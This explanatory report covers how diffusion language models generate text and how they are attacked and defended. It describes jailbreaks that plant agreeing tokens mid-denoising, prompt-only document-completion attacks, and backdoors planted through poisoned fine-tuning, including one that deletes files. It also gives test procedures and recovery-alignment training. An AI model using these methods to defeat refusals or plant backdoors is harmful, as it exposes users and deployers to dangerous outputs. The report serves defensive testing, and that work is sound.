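# Security risks of diffusion language models and defences suited to how they denoise text

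## How diffusion language models write text and where an attacker can reach them

A diffusion language model produces text by improving a whole passage over several steps. Conventional language models work from left to right, predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and do not go back to revise. Diffusion comes from image generation, where a model starts with random noise and removes a little at every step. Words cannot change slightly the way pixels can, so the most common design for text, masked diffusion, uses blanks as its noise. Training replaces words with a blank symbol called the mask token, and the model generates text by filling in the blanks.

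The main attraction of diffusion language models is speed. A left-to-right model runs its whole network once for every token, while a diffusion model can generate several tokens in one run. In *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) put the speed at thousands of tokens per second on standard graphics processors.

LLaDA and Dream are the two open models that security researchers test most often, and MMaDA extends the same approach to images. Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion and Inception's Mercury are closed, meaning their developers have not released the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). These systems have grown large. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the open design to 100 billion parameters. In October, *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reported the release of Mercury 3, which is more than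 40 times the size of the first Mercury, according to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*.

Much of the security practice around chatbots assumes that they write text in reading order. How much of it applies to diffusion language models depends on how these models use masking, both in training and when generating text.

### Training: blanking words and restoring them

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that most later work uses as its reference. For each training passage, the training program draws a number *t* at random between 0 and 1, then blanks each token independently with probability *t*. This step is called the forward process. At *t* = 0.25, an eight-word sentence loses two words on average, and at *t* = 1 it loses all of them. The network takes the blanked passage as input and returns, for every blank,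 a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

The training objective scores those probabilities:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in B}\log p_i$$

Here $B$ is the set of blank positions in one damaged passage, and $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigned to the correct token at position $i$. Visible words lie outside $B$ and add nothing to the loss. Training lowers the average loss over many passages, values of *t* and random choices of blanks. The logarithm is the usual cross-entropy penalty, which is close to zero when $p_i$ is near one and grows as $p_i$ falls.

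Suppose *t* is 0.25, two words are blank, and the network gives the correct words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The penalties are 0.22 and 0.69, and dividing their sum by 0.25 gives a loss of about 3.7. The division compensates for the small number of blanks in a lightly masked passage. It also makes the average loss an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the likelihood that the model assigns to real text.

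Earlier networks such as BERT also learned to fill blanks, but at a fixed masking rate. The random rate lets the model generate text, because training then covers every stage from an almost finished passage to the fully masked state, in which every position is blank. To turn the model into an assistant, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and answers, masking only tokens in the answers.

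During this training, the visible words in a passage are always right because they come from the data, but in use they come from the network's own earlier predictions or from anyone else who can write into the answer. Kuleshov and colleagues describe this mismatch as a property of standard diffusion training in general, and note that further training on the model's own output can correct it. The network also receives no record of how a passage reached its current state. LLaDA does not take the masking rate as an input, since the correct prediction depends only on the visible words. The network therefore receives the same input whether an attacker inserted a word or the model predicted it.

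### Generation: predict every blank, keep some, repeat

A program called the sampler runs the trained network repeatedly. It first sets the answer's length and fills every position with a mask token. At each denoising step, the network predicts all the masked positions at once, and the sampler keeps some predictions and masks the rest again, following a remasking rule. In theory the choice should be random, but Nie and colleagues got good results by keeping the predictions with the highest probability, and Kuleshov and colleagues report that every open-source diffusion model now relies on some measure of confidence.

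A committed token is a prediction that the sampler has kept, and later steps treat it as given. The steps repeat until no blank remains. The denoising trajectory is the series of partly filled texts that these steps produce.

The following example uses invented confidence values. A user asks for a sentence about a baker. The answer has eight positions, each word counts as one token, and the sampler has three steps. Under LLaDA's schedule, the sampler must have committed a total of two tokens after the first step, five after the second and eight after the third.

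| Position | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 0.93, kept | The | The |
| 2 | baker 0.88, kept | baker | baker |
| 3 | sells 0.41 | sells 0.79, kept | sells |
| 4 | warm 0.30 | fresh 0.58 | fresh 0.83, kept |
| 5 | bread 0.62 | bread 0.90, kept | bread |
| 6 | in 0.35 | at 0.49 | at 0.77, kept |
| 7 | the 0.71 | the 0.84, kept | the |
| 8 | morning 0.28 | market 0.52 | market 0.81, kept |

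After step 1, the answer consists of "The baker" and six blanks. The network also guessed a word for each blank, but the sampler discarded those guesses. With two words in place, the network's predictions change from "warm" to "fresh" and from "morning" to "market". Step 2 leaves "The baker sells ___ bread ___ the ___", and step 3 fills the remaining three blanks. The first two have settled words on both sides, but the last has them only on its left.

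Now suppose the sampler had kept "morning" at step 1. Every later prediction would have had to fit that word, and the result would probably have been a sentence about bread that the baker sells in the morning. Keeping one word near the end of the sentence at an early step would have changed the words before it. This change is harmless, but the mechanism is the same when the word is one an attacker wants.

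In plain masked diffusion, a position that has left the masked state keeps its token for all remaining steps. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats this as a defining property of the design. The word "remasking" can be misleading because it has two meanings. LLaDA's rule blanks only predictions from the current step, while Kuleshov and colleagues use the word for newer samplers that also blank tokens from earlier steps, so that the network can correct its mistakes. A deployer should find out which kind of sampler a model uses, because a harmful word stays in the answer if earlier tokens are permanent, but a refusal can disappear if they are not.

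Most current systems also divide the answer into blocks. They write the blocks from left to right and use diffusion only inside each one. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 16 tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for LLaDA and 256 for Google's DiffusionGemma. DiffusionGemma starts from random words instead of blanks, so any defence that relies on mask tokens needs to be tested separately on it.

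### How this differs from writing left to right

Masked diffusion fills many positions at once. The network predicts each blank from the committed text alone, without knowing which words the sampler will accept elsewhere in the same step. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where each word is plausible but the pair is wrong. In the baker sentence, "at" and "market" arrived together in step 3, and the procedure did not guarantee that they would match. Faster settings make this more common. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) gives an average of around 20 tokens per run of the network. A safety monitor that inspects the text between runs would have far fewer chances to step in than with a left-to-right model.

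Parallel prediction also helps the defender. Running the model once on a fully masked answer gives the defender a prediction for every position before the sampler has kept any words. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) build a detector on these early predictions in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*.

In masked diffusion, any visible word can influence any blank, whether the word comes before or after it. In a left-to-right model, the end of an answer cannot affect its beginning because the end has not been written yet. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts masked diffusion's use of context on both sides among its strengths, since it makes editing and infilling natural. A program can blank out part of a document, and the model completes it from the surrounding text without special training for the task. But anyone who controls the text *after*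 a gap can also influence what the model writes in it.

The sampler in a diffusion model can also settle the last word of a passage before the first. Safety-trained chatbots usually refuse in their opening words, and a left-to-right model builds everything afterwards on that opening. In a diffusion model, later words may be in place while the opening is still blank, which is one reason refusals can fail partway through generation. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces such problems to dependencies between denoising steps that left-to-right models do not have. Wang and colleagues point out that detection rules built around consecutive next-token predictions cannot be applied unchanged to a model that writes in another order.

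Generating text in blocks limits how far later context can influence earlier text and how freely the model can choose the order in which it fills in tokens, because a later block cannot change one that is already complete. These effects stay within about a dozen words with 16-token blocks but cover a long paragraph with 256-token blocks. A test result for one block size or number of steps is therefore weak evidence about another, and deployers should test the settings that users will get.

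### Basic security terms

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker does not change the model itself.

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that stays hidden until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in the input. The payload is the output or behaviour that the trigger activates, for example a harmful command inside generated code. In one backdoored coding model that Wang and colleagues examined, an everyday polite word triggered a command that deletes files. An ordinary user could set off such a backdoor by accident, long after it was planted.

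The two threats can overlap. In *BadDLM*, Zhai, Ji and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of backdoor in LLaDA and Dream. One kind made the model comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them when the trigger was present.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's intended output. The rate depends on how researchers judge success. Zhai and colleagues searched for fixed patterns when the target was a brand name or a piece of code, and had another language model judge the output when the target was a hostile tone or compliance with a harmful request. An untouched LLaDA scored 2.7% on their brand-name test because it sometimes mentioned the brand without being attacked, so an attack success rate is more informative alongside the untouched model's score.

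The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. Wang and colleagues report their main detection results at a rate of 5%, which is normal in research but demanding for a deployed service. A service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day would hold back 5,000 of them. If ten other prompts that day contained a real trigger, at most about one in 500 flags would be correct.

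The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that an attacker has altered. Clean utility is how well a model performs on ordinary inputs that contain no trigger. White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal predictions. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

### What each attacker can reach

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacks on diffusion language models in the current literature can be grouped by four levels of access.

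| What the attacker can reach | What the attacker can do with it | Deployments that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | Attempt a jailbreak, or supply the trigger for a backdoor that is already there | Hosted chat, and every other deployment that takes input from outside |
| The partly filled answer or the sampler | Place words in the answer before or between steps; change the remasking rule or the number of steps | Infilling and editing interfaces in part (the text around the gap); open weights in full |
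| Some of the training data | Link a trigger to a payload through altered examples, while the developer's training procedure stays normal | Any model, hosted or open, whose developer trains on text from outside sources |
| The whole fine-tuning run of a checkpoint later published | Choose the data, the masking and the objective together | Open weights from a third party, and hosted services that run on them |

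A member of the public who uses a hosted chat service controls only the prompt. The provider runs the sampler and returns the finished answer. This is the narrowest form of exposure, but it does not rule out tampering with the model before the provider installed it.

Diffusion models give attackers an additional target, the partly filled answer. The most direct attacks alter the text between denoising steps. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026) describes one and notes that it needs white-box access to the intermediate states, so it poses less immediate danger to closed models such as Gemini Diffusion. Anyone who downloads an open model has that access, so safety training on such a model cannot be relied on as the only barrier against a determined user. The deployer of a hosted copy can still deny that user access to the sampler.

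Infilling interfaces give users an intermediate level of access. Inception sells chat, fill-in-the-middle and editing services on its Mercury models. For fill-in-the-middle, the customer sends the code before and after the cursor, and the model returns what belongs between them. The customer cannot access the denoising steps, but can fix the text on both sides of the gap, which is much of what an attacker would want from a partly filled answer. Someone other than the customer may also have written that text. A programmer's file often contains code from colleagues, libraries or strangers, and an editor may send all of it. A security review that covers only the chat service would miss this route.

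Attackers who can alter training data have less control than those who run the training. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream with a poisoning rate of 10%. Attack success rates were between 38% and 54% when they only added poisoned examples to otherwise ordinary fine-tuning, and all above 90% when they also altered the masking during training. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also found simple data poisoning much weaker than an attack on the masking process.

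A payload that works four times in ten is still enough for an attacker whose backdoored model has many users. But 10% of a training set is a large share for an outsider to control. Much smaller shares may be enough in other settings. In a slide presentation for NIST, Vassilev put the share of data that can induce failures at roughly 0.001%. That figure is for chatbots in general and comes without a success rate for diffusion models. In LLaDA's pretraining text, 0.001% would be 23 million tokens.

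### Why deployers adopt checkpoints from third parties

Few organisations can train their own models, so an attacker's control of a whole fine-tuning run is more than a remote concern. Pretraining LLaDA took 2.3 trillion tokens and 130,000 hours on H800 graphics processors, or nearly 15 years on a single one. Nie and colleagues ran it once, without tuning the settings. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a successor trained on 12 trillion tokens, which stayed at 8 billion parameters because compute was limited.

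Converting a left-to-right model is a cheaper way to obtain a diffusion model, but it also begins with someone else's weights. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dream 7B*. Thakoor reports that converting Google's Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma used under 10% of the original model's token budget. An organisation that adopts a converted model depends on the integrity of the original training, the conversion and any later fine-tuning.

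Attackers can also build on pretrained models. Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes a pretrained diffusion model and publishes the result as a helpful version for a specialist field. Their backdoors needed only 4,000 training examples, most of them clean. Cao and colleagues describe a user who downloads such a checkpoint, checks that it writes well on normal inputs, and deploys it. That check is close to useless against a competent attacker. LLaDA scored 65.5 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, before Zhai and colleagues planted their backdoors, and between 65.3 and 65.4 afterwards.

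Open weights give the defender one clear advantage, because anyone who downloads a checkpoint has white-box access to it and can search it for a backdoor. Wang and colleagues assume a defender who has this access and perhaps a small set of verified clean examples, but who doesn't know the trigger, the payload or the poisoned data. A customer of a hosted service cannot run such a search, and should ask the provider where the weights came from, who fine-tuned them, and what tests the provider ran on the version now in use.

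## Testing whether refusals hold while text is being denoised

The usual safety test sends a model a list of harmful requests and counts the refusals. For a masked diffusion model, this tests only answers that start fully masked. Anyone with the weights can instead start the model from a partly filled answer, and users of an infilling service can do nearly the same. A model that gives harmful answers to 2 of 100 requests when the answer starts fully masked can give them to nearly all 100 when a quarter of the answer is already filled in.

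### Why a refusal can fail partway through

If a token that agrees to a harmful request appears at an intermediate denoising step, the later steps tend to complete a harmful answer. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2025) calls this the priming vulnerability. An attacker can similarly suppress a left-to-right model's refusal by supplying the first few words of its answer, but in a diffusion model the token can be anywhere in the answer.

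Yamabe and Sakuma trace the problem to safety training, which teaches the model to produce a safe answer from a fully masked one. This lowers the probability of a harmful answer when the whole answer is masked. The probability of the same answer is higher when part of it is already visible, and lowering the first probability does not guarantee that the second falls. LLaDA's fine-tuning masks answers at random rates, so its training examples also include partly masked refusals. But the visible words in those examples come from refusals too, so the model is not trained to refuse after it has begun to comply.

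To measure the effect, Yamabe and Sakuma took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and used a model without safety training to write a harmful answer to each. At a chosen step, they replaced the tested model's predictions with the prepared answer, then let the sampler continue. Answers had 128 tokens and 128 steps, so a swap at step 1 planted one token and a swap at step 32 planted about 32. The table gives the percentage of finished answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged harmful, averaged over three runs. LLaDA 1.5 is a version of LLaDA with further preference training.

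| Step of the swap | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | MMaDA as released | MMaDA after safety training from the fully masked state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 2.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 90.0 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 44.0 | 35.0 | 93.7 | 25.3 |
| 8 | 68.7 | 62.0 | 94.7 | 49.3 |
| 16 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 98.3 | 80.7 |
| 32 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 94.7 |

The last column is the best evidence for the explanation. The released MMaDA has no safety training and fails without any attack. Yamabe and Sakuma trained it with a reward for safe answers, always starting from the fully masked state, and its failure rate on plain requests fell from 79.7% to 2.0%. A conventional test would have shown near-complete success, yet 16 planted tokens still produced harmful answers four times in five. They propose also training on partly filled harmful answers, as does *A2D* (2025).

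The figures for late swaps need careful interpretation because, once 32 tokens of a harmful answer are in place, the judge is partly scoring the tester's own text. Yamabe and Sakuma also concede that a coherent safe answer is practically impossible by then. The first rows are more informative, since one token out of 128 contains almost no harmful content.

Yamabe and Sakuma also measured the probability of refusal directly. They placed a single word in the middle of a blank answer to one harmful request and added up the probabilities that LLaDA assigned to common refusal phrases. Words that signal agreement or a next step lowered this total most. Words naming weapons had no consistent effect, probably because refusals often repeat them, and some unrelated everyday words also lowered the total. A filter that scans partly filled answers for dangerous vocabulary would therefore miss many of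 the tokens that make refusal less likely. Across the full request set, a swap at step 4 brought the refusal probability close to zero.

These experiments require control of the sampler. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) treats such access as a separate category and warns against comparing the results directly with white-box or black-box figures for left-to-right models. But an attacker can also exploit the weakness through the prompt alone. Yamabe and Sakuma adapted GCG, an established method that uses a model's gradients to find a string to append to a request. Calculating the likelihood of a harmful answer over every possible denoising path is intractable, so they optimised the model's first prediction instead. They reasoned that an answer that is likely at the first step becomes more likely as more of it appears. The attack succeeded on 58% of requests with LLaDA,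 against 20% for a version that estimated the full likelihood by sampling, and took about a twentieth of the time. Computing the gradients requires the model's weights, so the attack matters most to providers who host a public checkpoint, since an attacker can prepare the string on a downloaded copy.

Two reports from July 2025 describe attacks that exploit how diffusion models generate text. Wen, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Devil behind the mask* that existing safety training fails to protect these models against harmful prompts that contain masked text. Zhang, Xie and colleagues reported that jailbreaks written for left-to-right models transfer poorly to diffusion models, while attacks designed for parallel generation often succeed.

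### How the remasking rule and the early tokens shape the outcome

Even without a planted token, the words the sampler keeps constrain the rest of the answer. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) examined the first three steps and first eight positions of LLaDA's answers to disguised harmful requests. Deep in the network, words of refusal and words of agreement both had high probability, at different positions. When a word of agreement is slightly more probable, the usual confidence rule keeps it and masks the refusal again, so the next step is conditioned only on the agreement.

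Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the confidence rule with a random choice of which predictions to keep. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate was about 10 percentage points higher under the confidence rule. But random remasking also raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another language model. High perplexity usually means clumsy or broken writing. A deployer who changes the remasking rule to improve quality or speed may also change the refusal rate, and should repeat the safety tests.

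In a second experiment, Li and colleagues fixed the opening of the answer. A word of agreement raised the success rate of openly harmful requests by 76.9 points, and an apology lowered that of disguised requests by 24.3 points. Because these figures come from different kinds of request, they can't be used to compare the strength of the two words fairly. They then inserted the apology at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of the 64 denoising steps. Earlier insertion helped more, and an early apology cut the success rate by about 22.6 points more than one inserted midway.

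This seems to contradict the table above, where later swaps did more harm, but the experiments planted different amounts of text. Li and colleagues inserted the same word at every step, whereas in Yamabe and Sakuma's design a later swap also leaves more planted tokens in the text. A single word has most influence while nearly everything else is blank, and a large enough piece of harmful text prevails even when it arrives late. A test that changes only when the swap happens cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of text.

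### Refusal and compliance as an energy landscape

In September, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) combined these observations into one framework in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*. They build on an earlier proof that masked diffusion follows a least-effort path from blanks to finished text, and picture safe and harmful answers as two basins with a barrier between them. Safety training makes a harmful request start in the safe basin. A jailbreak either hides which basin the request belongs in or pushes the text over the barrier during denoising.

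To make the picture measurable, they compare the probability of 36 refusal words with that of 32 compliance words at every blank:

$$\Delta E=\sum_{i\in M}\log\frac{R_i}{C_i}$$

Here $M$ is the set of blank positions, and $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the total probabilities of refusal words and compliance words at position $i$. A positive sum places the text on the safe side. If refusal words have a total probability of 0.06 at a position and compliance words 0.02, that position adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the sum. If a newly committed word reverses the two probabilities, the position subtracts 1.1 instead.

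Because context works in both directions, one token can shift all the terms at once. If it affects each position equally, the total shift grows with the number of blanks, which would explain why a single early token matters so much. Bach and colleagues found that the influence was roughly equal across positions for attacks that plant text in Dream's starting state, but much less so in LLaDA.

They tracked this sum during denoising for 400 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, with 128-token answers. The sum stayed positive for plain harmful requests. The model partly recovered after a swap at step 1 but not after a swap at step 8. When the attack planted text in the starting state, the sum began near zero and fell to the harmful side.

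The same comparison at the fully masked state shows whether the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones before it commits a word. The ratio of refusal to compliance words was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 and Dream, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one 86% to 90% of the time. For attacks that plant text beforehand, this figure dropped to between 15% and 49%, below the 50% expected by chance. A single measurement at the start therefore misses these attacks, as does a refusal test that only starts from the fully masked state.

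Bach and colleagues therefore added two signals that track how fast the predictions change during denoising. For every attack tested, the three signals together ranked attacks above harmless requests at least 83% of the time. That was not always enough for a usable alarm, because with the false-positive rate limited to 10%, the detector caught 26% of attempts with one planted-text attack and 20% with the other on LLaDA, compared with 91% and 70% on Dream.

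The framework also includes a proof that the predictions must change by a minimum amount to cross the barrier, but the proof applies to the word-based sum, which is only a proxy for an answer's meaning. When Bach and colleagues gave LLaDA harmful requests in Chinese, it refused 73% of them in Chinese, but the English word lists missed those refusals and the detector's catch rate fell from 78% to 6%. Deriving new lists from the model's Chinese output largely restored the starting ratio. Their stress tests varied one setting at a time in two known attacks, and they left testing against an adaptive attacker to future work.

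### Evidence that denoising suppresses harmful output

In *A Fragile Guardrail*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran GCG against LLaDA 1.5 and obtained harmful answers to only 16% of requests, far below the known rates for left-to-right models. For some requests, the model's early predictions began with agreement, but the finished answer was a refusal.

Their explanation is that each denoising step removes some of the remaining risk. Let $D_t$ be the probability that the text is unsafe with $t$ steps to go. He and colleagues assume that every step multiplies this probability by a factor $\alpha_t$ below 1, or shrinks it even more. If an attack disturbs the text with $k$ steps left, the risk in the finished answer is then limited to

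$$D_0\le D_k\,\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_k$$

If the risk is 0.8 after the attack and each of the 20 remaining steps multiplies it by 0.9, the finished answer would be unsafe less than 10% of the time.

The shrinking is an assumption supported by experiments. He and colleagues sampled ten answers at each denoising step for 100 requests and counted those without a refusal phrase. The share without one fell steadily under GCG and two methods that rewrite prompts automatically, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. The curves were similar for LLaDA and Dream. Some of the fall may come from the measure itself, since an early draft can lack an intact refusal phrase simply because its words do not fit together yet.

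The finished answers also support the claim that older jailbreaks do poorly against diffusion models. On HarmBench, PAIR got harmful answers to 33% of requests from LLaDA and 2% from Dream. AutoDAN-Turbo got them to 8% from LLaDA and 1% from Dream. Both attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o, but that comparison cannot isolate the effect of denoising, because small models limited to 128 tokens may also write less that a judge would call harmful.

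The protection largely fails when a harmful request is placed inside a harmless-looking structured document. He et al. asked models to complete such documents, an attack that needs only the prompt. On JailbreakBench, the attack produced harmful answers to 86% of requests with LLaDA, 87% with LLaDA 1.5 and 33% with Dream. Their estimates of the combined factor stayed close to 1, so the later steps removed almost none of the risk. ReNeLLM, an older method that rewrites a request as well as embedding it, reached only 63% on LLaDA.

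They also tried the approach on Google's closed Gemini Diffusion, by hand because the model had no public programming interface. For 5 of 10 requests, it produced at least one unsafe answer within five attempts. With only ten requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%, but the result shows that the weakness is not confined to open research models. The ICML conference lists the paper under a later title, *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*.

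### Why both findings can be true

He and colleagues changed the prompt and left the answer blank, while Yamabe and Sakuma changed the answer. In plain masked diffusion, a token stays once the sampler commits it, so the agreement that disappeared in He and colleagues' example was presumably a prediction that the sampler had not yet committed. Safety training can still shift such predictions towards a refusal at the next step, but this is much harder once the sampler has committed the words.

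After Yamabe and Sakuma's swap at step 32, 96 steps remained and 96.7% of LLaDA's answers were still harmful. If we take that percentage as a rough value for $D_0$, the 96 factors multiply to at least 0.967. They therefore average above 0.999 per step, which means suppression had practically stopped. In Bach and colleagues' curves, the change comes earlier, with partial recovery after a swap at step 1 and none after step 8.

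The results for structured documents fit the same account. The answer starts blank, but the prompt makes an outline a more natural beginning than an apology. He and colleagues suggest that the model settles this outline early and then fills it in. Taken together, the results most plausibly show that denoising strengthens whichever answer the prompt and the committed tokens already favour, so it protects the user if that answer is a refusal but otherwise makes a refusal less likely.

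A low success rate for a jailbreak designed for autoregressive models is weak evidence that a diffusion model is safe. GCG's success rate against LLaDA was 0% in Li and colleagues' tests, but 20% or 58% in Yamabe and Sakuma's, depending on what the attack optimised. A deployer who reads that a model resists GCG should ask whether the testers adapted the attack to diffusion.

### Why keyword and judge scores differ

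Keyword scoring counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Judge scoring uses another model to classify the answer as harmful or harmless. The two scores can differ very widely. For AutoDAN-Turbo against LLaDA on HarmBench, He and colleagues report a success rate of 65% by keyword and 8% by judge. Keyword scoring counts evasive, irrelevant or garbled answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrases.

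Keyword scoring can also mistake harmful answers for refusals. After the swap at step 32, Yamabe and Sakuma's keyword score for LLaDA was 73%, well below the 97% from GPT-4o's scoring. A diffusion model can put an apology in the middle or at the end of an otherwise harmful answer, and the keyword method then records a refusal. He and colleagues' keyword list includes "illegal", so an answer that gives full instructions but warns that the act is illegal would count as safe.

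Judges also disagree. In Yamabe and Sakuma's tests of PAIR against LLaDA, GPT-4o rated 44% of answers harmful, while the safety classifier Llama Guard rated only 5% harmful. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports a higher figure from Llama Guard for Dream under one defence. Llama Guard rated 84.0% of answers unsafe, while HarmBench's judge found a success rate of 33.3%. Those answers had a perplexity of 537, so many were probably too garbled to carry out the request but still contained unsafe material.

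When the tester has planted text in the answer, the judge's verdict also depends on whether it reads the whole answer or only the part the model wrote. *The Tokens Strike Back* reports scores for both the whole answer, which is what a user would receive, and the model's part alone.

### A test procedure

1. Choose the starting states. Begin with plain harmful requests and a fully masked answer, then add disguised requests and requests inside documents to complete. Next, start from partly filled answers with 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 planted tokens out of 128. Keep the number of tokens fixed while changing the step at which they appear, and include neutral words as a control. For an infilling service, place the text on both sides of the gap.

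2. Vary the number of steps. Test one token per step and the faster setting that users will get, for example 128, 64 and 32 steps for 128 tokens. For plain JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA, Yamabe and Sakuma report 2% harmful answers at 128 steps, and He and colleagues 15% at 32. Both used GPT-4o as the judge, but other settings may have differed, so the gap is a reason to run the comparison and no proof that speed caused it.

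3. Compare remasking rules. Run the confidence rule, random remasking and whatever rule the service uses. If the sampler can blank committed tokens again, save the intermediate texts and check whether a refusal appears and later vanishes. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* offers a useful measure for such records, the share of risky tokens that stay risky over the following steps.

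4. Change the block length and the answer length. Test blocks of 32 tokens, the service's own setting and one block for the whole answer, and plant tokens in later blocks as well as the first. Bach and colleagues' detector caught 16% of one attack on Dream with 32-token blocks and 94% with 256-token blocks. Its catch rate for plain harmful requests to LLaDA fell from 82% to 32% as answers grew from 64 to 512 tokens. These are detection rates, so refusals may vary by a different amount.

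5. Run harmless requests at the same settings. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that sound risky, such as questions a cautious model might misread. Without such a control, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

The following results are invented. They show the percentage of 100 harmful requests that succeeded against one model, with answers of 128 tokens.

| Starting state | Steps | Remasking rule | Block length | No refusal phrase | Judged harmful, whole answer | Judged harmful, new text only |
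|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully masked | 128 | Confidence | 128 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Fully masked | 32 | Confidence | 32 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| One token of agreement at step 1 | 128 | Confidence | 128 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| One token of agreement at step 1 | 128 | Random | 128 | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| One token of agreement at step 1 | 32 | Confidence | 32 | 38 | 31 | 31 |
| 16 tokens of a harmful answer at step 16 | 128 | Confidence | 128 | 61 | 88 | 70 |
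| Fully masked, request inside a document | 128 | Confidence | 128 | 93 | 79 | 79 |

A developer who ran only the first test would report that the model gave no harmful answer to 98% of requests. Planting one token of agreement raises the failure rate to 18%, or to 31% at the faster setting with short blocks. With 16 planted tokens, the keyword score is too low because many harmful answers contain an apology. The judge's score in that test includes 18 points that come from the planted text alone. For a hosted chat service, the last row is the most urgent because any user can send such a request. The rows with planted tokens show a direct risk if the weights are public or the service offers infilling.

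The deployer should base its decision on the worst result that an attacker with the relevant access could obtain, since an average over all settings would hide it. Detecting small differences takes more requests or repeated runs, because two failures in 100 requests are compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.2% and 7%. These tests will also miss a refusal bypass planted in training, unless a prompt happens to contain its trigger.

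Testing every combination is practical. Six starting states, three step counts, two remasking rules and three block lengths make 108 settings, or 10,800 answers at 100 requests per setting. Bach and colleagues generated 5,050 answers per model in five to seven hours on one H100 graphics processor. At that rate, generating all 10,800 would take 11 to 15 hours, plus the time needed to judge them.

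## Making refusals hold at every step and in any order

More of the usual safety training does little to protect a masked diffusion model once part of an answer is in place. In one baseline from *A2D*, extra fine-tuning on refusals cut LLaDA's harmful answers to plain requests from 14.6% to 5.0%. But DIJA, an attack by Wen and colleagues that places fixed text between the blanks, still succeeded 79.6% of the time, down from 82.9%.

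Three published defences retrain the model on more than the fully masked state. Two others change the sampler without changing the weights. All five have results against DIJA on LLaDA, so that pairing is useful for comparing them.

### Training the model to recover from a harmful start

Yamabe and Sakuma train the model on answers that have already begun to comply, a method they call recovery alignment. The training program takes a harmful request and a harmful answer from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and reveals part of that answer as if the sampler had committed it. The model then fills the remaining blanks. A separate reward model scores the finished text for safety and usefulness, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that achieve

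$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(q,r_T)\big],\qquad r_t\sim m_t(\cdot\mid r),\qquad r_T\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,r_t)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $r$ the prepared harmful answer, $r_t$ the partly masked copy of $r$ given to the model at step $t$, $r_T$ the finished answer and $R$ the reward. Setting $t$ to 0 masks the whole answer and gives ordinary safety training.

Training with a larger $t$ teaches the model to withstand more harmful text, but it learns little if it starts with hard cases. Yamabe and Sakuma therefore raise $t$ linearly over 2,500 training steps. With a range of 0 to 32, for example, the model would face about 8 planted tokens a quarter of the way through training and 32 at the end. This schedule worked better than drawing $t$ at random, and much better than fixing it. When they set the maximum too high, the model learned to earn reward by producing meaningless text.

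The table gives the percentage of LLaDA's answers to JailbreakBench requests that GPT-4o judged harmful. The control used the same method but always started from the fully masked state.

| Attack | LLaDA as released | Control | Recovery alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 planted tokens | 44.0 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| 16 planted tokens | 88.7 | 76.7 | 8.3 |
| 32 planted tokens | 96.7 | 92.3 | 50.7 |
| DIJA | 92.0 | 82.3 | 35.7 |
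| GCG adapted to diffusion | 58.0 | 25.0 | 11.3 |
| PAIR | 44.3 | 26.3 | 10.0 |
| Crescendo (escalates over a conversation) | 81.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7 | 75.7 | 72.3 |

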